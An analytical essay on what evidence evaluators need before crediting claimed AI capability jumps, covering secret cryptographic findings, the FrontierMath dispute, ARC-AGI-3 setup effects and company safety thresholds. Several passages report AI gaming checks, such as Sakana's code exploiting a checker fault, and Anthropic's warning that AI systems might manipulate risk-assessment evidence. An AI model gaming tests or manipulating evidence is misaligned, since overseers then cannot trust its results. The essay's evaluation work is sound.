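Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in current use, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The confirmation is valuable because the agency has expert cryptographers, does not sell AI models, and would look foolish if the discovery turned out to have no substance.

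The confirmation is limited, though, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Martin does not indicate whether British cryptographers worked through the mathematics themselves. Whitehouse referred to one discovery, but two companies report finding weaknesses separately, so he may not have confirmed both findings. He left it to the NSA to say who made the discovery. The prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026), but that adds little if the office's information came from the same source.

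The news was also useful to the NCSC, which wants organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that the agency's deadlines "aren't optional". But he also said people should not worry about their bank accounts, and the agency did not change its timetable, so he was hardly exaggerating the danger.

The most important gap for judging what AI can do is that the companies did not say how much of the work the models did. They wrote that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could describe a model that worked alone for a day or a team of cryptographers who used one as an assistant for months. They also did not report how many attempts failed. Two successes suggest that the ability is not limited to one model, but without the dates, outsiders cannot rule out that news of one company's success prompted the other to look,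 much as a rumour preceded OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

Anthropic had published four other papers on cryptography that week, with results found by an internal version of Claude. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of the post-quantum standards. Publishing it was fairly safe, since nobody has a quantum computer powerful enough to use the methods. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that cryptographers read the papers and judged within a day that the attack was no practical threat, since it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

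Nobody could correct the rumours about the secret findings in the same way. Some people feared that banks would become vulnerable within days or weeks, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Secrecy may still have been the right choice, but it had drawbacks for the public as well as for evaluators.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

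FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were not dangerous, but Epoch kept them unpublished so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch then released a new version of its paper that acknowledged OpenAI's support, which the first four versions had not mentioned.

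A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email. The post's author believed most of them expected the questions to stay entirely private and only Epoch to run the test, but OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

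Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding source until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave a slightly different account, in which Epoch had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch acknowledged that failing to tell all of them was its own mistake.

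One contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI was keeping a promise not to train on the problems. Such a promise also doesn't prevent a company from testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score.

Epoch's main remedy was to hold back some of the solutions, a safeguard that should have been in place before the o3 score was reported. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was genuine but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until the held-out set was ready and Epoch had run its own test.

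Epoch has since compared results on the two groups of problems. Tier 4 contains the hardest ones.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI's access had inflated the scores, its models should have done better on the problems for which it had solutions. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro was overfit to them. On Tiers 1–3 they did better, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither of GPT-5.4's gaps is statistically significant.

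The comparison is reassuring but not very sensitive. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a rough 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from −5 to +25 points, so access could have helped a good deal. OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. On Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier than the others. Epoch could check this by comparing other companies' scores on the two groups, since their models have seen neither.

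For Tier 4, the newest results have made the question less important. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on the current version's 43 problems. That means one failure, so the model must have solved all but at most one of the held-out problems.

### Four ways to check private evidence

| Arrangement | What it can prove | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted outside body reruns the test | The model reaches the score under known settings | Access to the model, computing time and staff | Technical faults, unsuitable settings, or dependence on the company |
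| Outsiders supply secret problems | The model can solve problems whose answers it has not seen | Experts must keep writing new ones | Faulty problems, leaks or unexpected shortcuts |
| The company commits to its predictions in advance | It did not change a prediction after seeing the result | Very little | It commits to many predictions and reveals only the good ones |
| Auditors inspect the records | How many attempts failed and how much people helped | Weeks of skilled work and exposure of trade secrets | Missing, ambiguous or censored records |

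When an outside group reruns a test, the company no longer controls which scores the public sees, but the test settings can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. Both are real measurements that readers need, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement highlighted the second.

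Technical faults can also affect scores. When Epoch ran xAI's Grok 4 on 48 Tier 4 problems, the model scored 2%, but network errors affected eight of them. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. xAI paid for the evaluation, which could have compromised it, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes every result, terms worth copying in other evaluations.

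Cryptography may be getting its own reviewing body. In November, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose and respond to breaks in encryption. Steve Weis, who announced it, works at Anthropic but described the group as independent. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, notes that the group's website does not explain how it chooses cases, how it will publish findings or whether it has any formal authority. Outsiders would need this information before relying on the group's verdicts.

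A company can sometimes prove an ability without revealing its method by solving problems whose answers only the evaluators know. If it claims that it can break a cipher, outsiders can encrypt a random message and ask for it back. A correct answer would be nearly conclusive, though it would also reveal which cipher is weak. But this test works only if the attack is fast enough to run. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher needs 2¹²⁸ steps and a new one needs 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 270 million times faster, but a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years to finish it, so someone would have to read the mathematics to confirm the discovery.

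Mistakes in secret problems are also hard to find, because few people can check them. Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. On one of the harder problems, GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have skipped much of the intended work by finding a 2011 paper that the problem's author had not known about. A company that runs the model on its own computers may also be able to see the questions once outsiders submit them, so a strict tester would use each problem only once. Open problems with computer-checked proofs, like those Adamczewski and Bloom chose, avoid some of these difficulties because nobody has an answer to leak.

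Committing in advance takes the least effort of the four. A company writes down its prediction, uses a hash function to turn the text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. When it later releases the text, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. The text should include a long random string. Without one, if the text gave only a whole-number score from 0% to 100%, outsiders could fingerprint all 101 possibilities and find the right one.

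A fingerprint proves that the text existed by a certain date and has not changed since, but not that it is true. A company could publish fingerprints of ten different predictions and reveal only the successful one, so it should also state how many it has made and promise to reveal them all. It could also run the test privately before making its prediction, unless outsiders choose the test after the fingerprint is published. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish fingerprints of their descriptions of the cryptographic weaknesses. If they later published those descriptions, anyone could check what each company knew by the date of its fingerprint.

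Auditors can learn things that test scores don't show, such as how many attempts failed and which ideas came from people. The closest current example is METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, compared with the ten business days it had for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Even with access on this scale, the public must still rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. A company can also choose its auditor, limit what the auditor may publish, or end the arrangement after an unwelcome report. Contracts that fix the auditor's access and right to publish before the work starts would reduce these risks.

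An audit could supply much of the evidence missing from the cryptography announcement without helping attackers. A reviewer with a security clearance could read the models' logs and report how long the models ran, how many attempts failed and how much the researchers guided them, without naming any algorithms.

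## What evidence should evaluators require before crediting a capability jump?

An evaluator should credit a capability jump only after people with no stake in the result have confirmed it on new problems and established that the AI system did the decisive work. The gain should also exceed the earlier trend on several kinds of task, measured with the same test setup. Precautions can start on much weaker evidence, because failing to prepare for a real jump may do far more harm than preparing for one that never happened.

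### Minimum and stronger evidence

| Part of the claim | Minimum evidence | Stronger evidence | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The data and code, or the full proof, in a form that outsiders can check | A replication by people with no stake, or for a proof, a Lean check and an expert's reading of the statement | Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer, whose code exploited a fault in the checking program |
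| New | A specialist's literature search for each contribution | A problem whose answer nobody had published, or a public call for earlier work | GPT-5's ten Erdős problems, which mathematicians had already solved |
| Better than existing methods | A comparison with the strongest existing method, with equal tuning and computing power, on the real outcome | A contest in which rivals enter their own methods and outsiders keep score | Google's chip-placement agent, which lost to a commercial program that the original paper left out |
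| Done by the AI | Complete logs of prompts, hints, restarts and human choices | A rerun by outsiders from the bare question | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for which staff moved ideas between groups of agents |
| General | The result of every attempt on a list fixed in advance | A fresh set of problems that outsiders choose | Google's Aletheia, which found five apparently new solutions in 700 attempts |

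Strong evidence in one row cannot make up for missing evidence in another. However, an evaluator of AI research automation can sometimes do without novelty if the system could not have retrieved the result, as with First Proof's unpublished questions. The A-Lab and MatterGen cases show how easily a search can miss earlier work.

### What the less obvious requirements involve

Two methods can run on the same computer and still be tuned unequally. Trying many settings inflates a score, much as rerunning an experiment and keeping the luckiest result does. If a typical change of settings moves the score by 2 points, a team that tries 200 combinations will probably find one about 5.5 points above the average, and will seem to beat an equally good method that it ran only once. An evaluator should ask how many settings the team tried for each method. Ideally, someone who wants the older method to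 win should tune it.

Comparing methods at a single, equal amount of computing power can also mislead, because some methods work well within minutes and others improve for days. A graph of quality against computing power used is fairer, and it shows whether a new method is better or has simply had more processors.

Measuring the real outcome is often slow or expensive, but testing a random sample can reduce the time and cost. If chemists made 30 of GNoME's predicted crystals, chosen at random, and 24 turned out as predicted, the true share of correct predictions would probably lie between about 60% and 90%. That range is wide, but it would settle whether most of the predictions are sound, and it would be much more informative than another hundred thousand calculated energies.

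How much failed attempts matter depends on who or what checks the answers. Suppose an agent solves 1% of the problems it tries. If a computer can recognise the correct answer, the low success rate only makes each solution more expensive. But if experts have to read about a hundred answers to find a correct one, the agent may be useless. When a company reports one success without the number of attempts, evaluators should credit it only with showing that success is possible.

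Logs of human help should be automatic and start before the work does, because people who reconstruct their contribution afterwards tend to forget the hints that seemed obvious. The logs should also cover the choice of problem and the choice of which answer to publish, since either can involve more expertise than any prompt. Google's AI co-scientist had read a paper whose title contained much of the answer, and others could take that into account once the researchers disclosed it.

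A fresh test set protects against leakage, but it may be harder or easier than the old one. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old problems and 60% on the new ones. If several other models, which had no access to either set, also drop by 20 points, the new problems are harder. If the others score the same on both sets, the first model had probably seen some of the old answers.

People with no stake can be hard to find, because those who know a field well enough to rerun a test often compete in it. Several critics of Google's chip-placement work, for example, had helped build rival programs. When no qualified person is neutral, the two sides can agree on the test, the settings and the meaning of each possible result before anyone runs it, so that neither can object to the rules after losing.

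### Existing standards

Several groups have written standards that cover part of this table.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a 32-item checklist for preventing common errors and omissions in scientific research that uses machine learning to make predictions, take measurements or answer other questions. Each item comes with guidance and further reading for researchers new to the methods. The checklist is most useful for the rows on correctness, baselines and generality. It is less useful for autonomy because it was designed for people who use a model as a tool and clearly did the research themselves.

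A checklist also depends on honest and accurate answers. Kapoor and Narayanan found the leakage in studies of civil war only by going through the code, and a researcher who doesn't know about a leak will truthfully report that there is none.

A working group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* in June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools and computing resources they used, search actively for the human sources of an AI system's ideas, and say openly when they cannot attribute an idea. It suggests that AI-generated results might need a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission.

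The working group objects to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper. It argues that these announcements exaggerate the role of automated tools, play down earlier human work, and mislead the public by presenting particular mathematical tasks as measures of general reasoning. These complaints closely match the rows on autonomy and generality.

Two recommendations in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* suit mathematicians better than evaluators. The first is that results should appear in peer-reviewed venues. But Lean users certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, so evaluators who waited for a journal to review it would have learned nothing more about whether it was correct. The second is that only people should receive credit. That may be right for authorship, but evaluators have to work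 out how much the AI system contributed, whoever's name is on the paper.

Reporting standards for AI evaluations come closest to what evaluators do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how the reports developers publish with new models should cover tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three reports from spring 2025, partly to find improvements that developers could easily make and to learn which criteria were hard to meet.

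The same approach would work for tests of AI research ability, but for a claimed jump, evaluators should treat the minimum evidence in each relevant row as a requirement and use points only to compare reports that meet it. Otherwise, a total score can hide a serious omission. If a standard had 20 criteria and a report met all of them except disclosing how many attempts failed, it would score 95%, yet nobody could tell how reliable the model was.

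Good reporting doesn't make a claim true. A developer can describe a badly designed test in full detail, but that detail lets readers see what is wrong with the test.

### The companies' thresholds for AI research

The three largest developers have each defined levels of AI research ability that call for stronger precautions. Anthropic's definitions are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, OpenAI's are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

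| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and AI is a plausible cause | Ambitious security projects, logging of critical work, outside review |
| OpenAI, "High" | The effect equals giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
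| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | Security level 4, if the whole industry adopts it |

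The same evidence could lead the three companies to different decisions. Suppose each found that AI had tripled the pace of progress. Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. OpenAI would not have met the speed test for "Critical", which requires a factor of five. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the pace was "substantially" faster, because it gives no number.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what it means by doubling the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still grows only threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold, which used to take three years. Doubling what researchers get done would therefore not be enough. The earlier rate used for comparison has to span at least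 three generations of models, so that one unusually good model cannot distort it.

Anthropic's definition also covers a doubling that the company expects but has not yet observed, which is why it could declare the threshold met in November based on forecasts. OpenAI's speed test instead requires the faster pace to last "several months". It gives four weeks as an example of a generation at that pace, so if "several months" means three, the company would have gone through about three generations before the test was met. Its other test, the superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not defining the term precisely enough to show when a model qualifies.

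None of the three companies has tied its decision to a fixed test score. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance, can follow the tests with expert studies, and then decides based on all the evidence. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will be decisive. It warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts will have to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

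Google DeepMind uses its own rate of progress as evidence of whether its models can speed up AI research. When a company tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack, criminals may try harder than its testers did. But nobody is likely to try much harder than Google to speed up AI research, so if its researchers see no acceleration, the model probably has no large hidden ability to provide it. The argument is sound, but it depends on records kept inside Google. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* is positive about several of this year's changes but concludes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

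Figures on AI use alone don't show that a company has reached one of these thresholds. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. The company also said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. "High" is defined by the effect that one good assistant would have on research. An agent-workday measures effort, so even a ratio of three agents per person is a proxy for that effect, as lines of code are.

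These rules are changing. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, including METR, would work inside the company under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Their stated subjects are alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Unless they also examine research ability, OpenAI will still decide for itself whether its models have reached its threshold for self-improvement.

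### One high score and a jump

A record score is evidence of a jump only if it is well above what the earlier trend predicted. Suppose the best score on some index rises by one point a month, and individual models typically land within 2 points of the line. Five months after a score of 50, the trend predicts 55. A new model that scores 58 is 3 points above the prediction, or one and a half times the usual scatter. With no change in the trend, a given model would land that high about 7% of the time, and if companies release ten models a year, there is an even chance that at least one will. Two or three models in a row that far above the trend would be much better evidence.

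Evaluators also have to hold the test setup fixed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it, in a run that ARC Prize verified. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

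ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference between the standard and adapted setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, with Strands Agents' software |
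| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, adapted for OpenAI's models |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100%, adapted for OpenAI's models |

Most of the 37-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted one comes from the setup. The newer model gained 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 on the adapted one, where its predecessor had already scored close to 100%. Comparing scores from different setups can even get the ranking of two models wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% on the adapted setup but almost 9 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard one.

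The adapted scores are legitimate. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official setup. With the two settings switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. A person who forgot everything except a few written notes after each move would also play badly, and commercial products don't normally impose that limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the adapted run at $19,000, against $26,000 for the standard one.

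Strands Agents tested its own software in the first row of the table, so that result deserves less weight than the ones ARC Prize verified. If the result holds, changing only the software raised an existing model's score from 30% to almost 100%. Some apparent capability jumps may therefore come from discovering abilities that a model already had.

Evaluators need to keep the same setup throughout to find out whether models are improving faster, but scores from the best available setup matter more for deciding on precautions, because that is the setup a capable user will build. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must use the best software they have, and the result still counts only as a lower limit on what the model can do.

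On the standard setup, the best score rose from under 1% when the test came out in March to 79% in November. This progress was extremely fast, but it is harder to say whether it was a jump, because the test has no trend from before March and developers could start working on its particular difficulties as soon as it appeared.

Evaluators should look for agreement across very different tasks. Three programming tests that measure the same skill provide little more evidence than one. Even the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index fell short on its ordinary office tasks. A jump in the ability to do AI research should appear in automatically scored tasks, in unpublished research questions judged by experts, and eventually in how fast a company's models improve. If it appears only in the automatically scored tasks, evaluators can credit a jump on tasks of that kind and leave the broader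 claim about AI research open.

### The case for strict standards and the cost of waiting

Other people build on the claims that evaluators credit. Before MIT disowned the study of an AI tool in a materials laboratory, a central bank and a government budget office had cited it. Forecasters feed such results into their models, and governments may base rules on the forecasts. A low bar for evidence also rewards the companies that make the boldest announcements and makes those that report their failures look weak by comparison. If evaluators credit several jumps that turn out to be false, fewer people will listen when they report a real one.

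The argument against waiting for replication is that AI may have changed completely before it is finished. The A-Lab team's correction took more than two years. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks AI can handle grows about a hundredfold in two years, and it would grow about 60% in just the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. By the time outsiders have thoroughly tested a model, its developer may have two better ones, and any harm from the first may already have happened.

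A strict check can be quick when the evidence is public. Outsiders found the fault in Sakana's results within days because the company had published its code, and public evidence also allowed a quick check in the Riemann hypothesis case. Other disputes, such as the one over Google's chip-placement agent, dragged on largely because one side held data that the other could not see. Evaluators can therefore shorten the wait by asking for the minimum evidence on the day of the announcement. Where secrecy is justified, a cleared auditor can start that day.

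Evaluators will still have to wait for some evidence, because a new training method has to be tried on new models and a laboratory result has to be repeated. Meanwhile, they must decide how to treat a claim that is neither confirmed nor refuted.

### Working out when to act

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a company's next system will be a real capability jump. The company then announces a jump. If such an announcement is twice as likely when the jump is real than when it isn't, the odds rise to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. An independent check then confirms the result. If that confirmation is ten times as likely when the jump is real, the odds rise to 20 to 4, or 83%.

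Whether to act also depends on what the mistakes cost. Let preparing for a false jump cost 1 unit and failing to prepare for a real one cost 9. If the probability of a real jump is *p*, precautions save 9*p* on average and waste 1 − *p*. They are worthwhile when

9*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* > 10%

A second evaluator might start at 5%. The table shows the results for both starting points, including what happens if the check fails, assuming that 90% of real jumps and 9% of false ones would pass.

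| Stage | Starting at 20% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 20% | 5% |
| After the announcement | 33% | 9.5% |
| After a successful check | 83% | 51% |
| After a failed check | 5% | 1% |

The first evaluator should have taken precautions before the company announced anything, because 20% is already above the 10% bar. The announcement doesn't change what this evaluator should do, and only a failed check would justify lifting the precautions. The second evaluator stays just below the bar until someone checks the result. The starting estimate therefore matters at least as much as the announcement, so evaluators have good reason to track trends all year.

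Credit needs a higher bar because the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. If an evaluator thinks crediting a false jump is four times as bad as being slow to credit a real one, the same calculation sets the bar at an 80% probability that the jump is real. The first evaluator could give credit after the successful check, while the second should ask for another check.

The multiplication is valid only if the check is independent. If the checkers work from records the company selected, whatever misled the company may mislead them too, and a factor of ten could shrink to two. The first evaluator would then reach only 50%.

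Some precautions also require stronger evidence of a capability jump than others. Keeping complete logs takes so little effort that even a 1% chance of a jump might justify it. Halting development, as OpenAI promises to do at its "Critical" capability level, could harm a company as much as being unprepared would harm everyone else. In that case, halting would require at least a 50% chance of a jump. An evaluator can start with the least burdensome precautions and add others as evidence accumulates.

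Developers sometimes act this way already. In February Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. On 7 August OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its new Astra model. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

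### Objections to a lower bar for precaution

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. Nobody has measured how much harm missing a jump in AI research would do. Someone who thinks it would do only twice as much harm as a false alarm would set the threshold at 33%. Someone who thinks it would do a thousand times as much would set it at about 0.1%, and then almost any rumour would justify action. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it shows people which number they disagree about. For cheap measures such as logging, quite different estimates lead to the same decision.

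Precautions may also prevent only part of the harm. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the world could end up less safe. If precautions avert only a third of the 9 units in the example above, the saving falls to 3 and the bar rises from 10% to 25%. This is a strong objection to an expensive pause by a single company, but a weak one to better security or outside review, which can help even if nobody else adopts them.

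False alarms would be common, since nine out of ten claims that an evaluator rates at exactly 10% should turn out to be false. Staff and governments may tire of them, and a company may welcome the publicity because strict safeguards suggest that its model is powerful. Evaluators can limit the damage by stating the probability each time and by announcing the end of a precaution as clearly as its beginning. They should also say that a precaution is not an endorsement, though some readers will ignore that, as they ignored the word "open" in the announcement about the Erdős problems.

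The hardest objection to answer is that if announcing a result brings burdensome precautions, a company can avoid them by keeping quiet, and evaluators would lose the evidence they most need. Precautions should therefore depend as little as possible on what companies choose to announce. Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are a partial example. The company sets them slightly below the critical levels, so that a warning comes before the next full assessment. But Google runs the tests, and it may raise an alert threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level. Regular tests by outsiders, on a schedule the company cannot change, would remove most of the advantage of keeping quiet.
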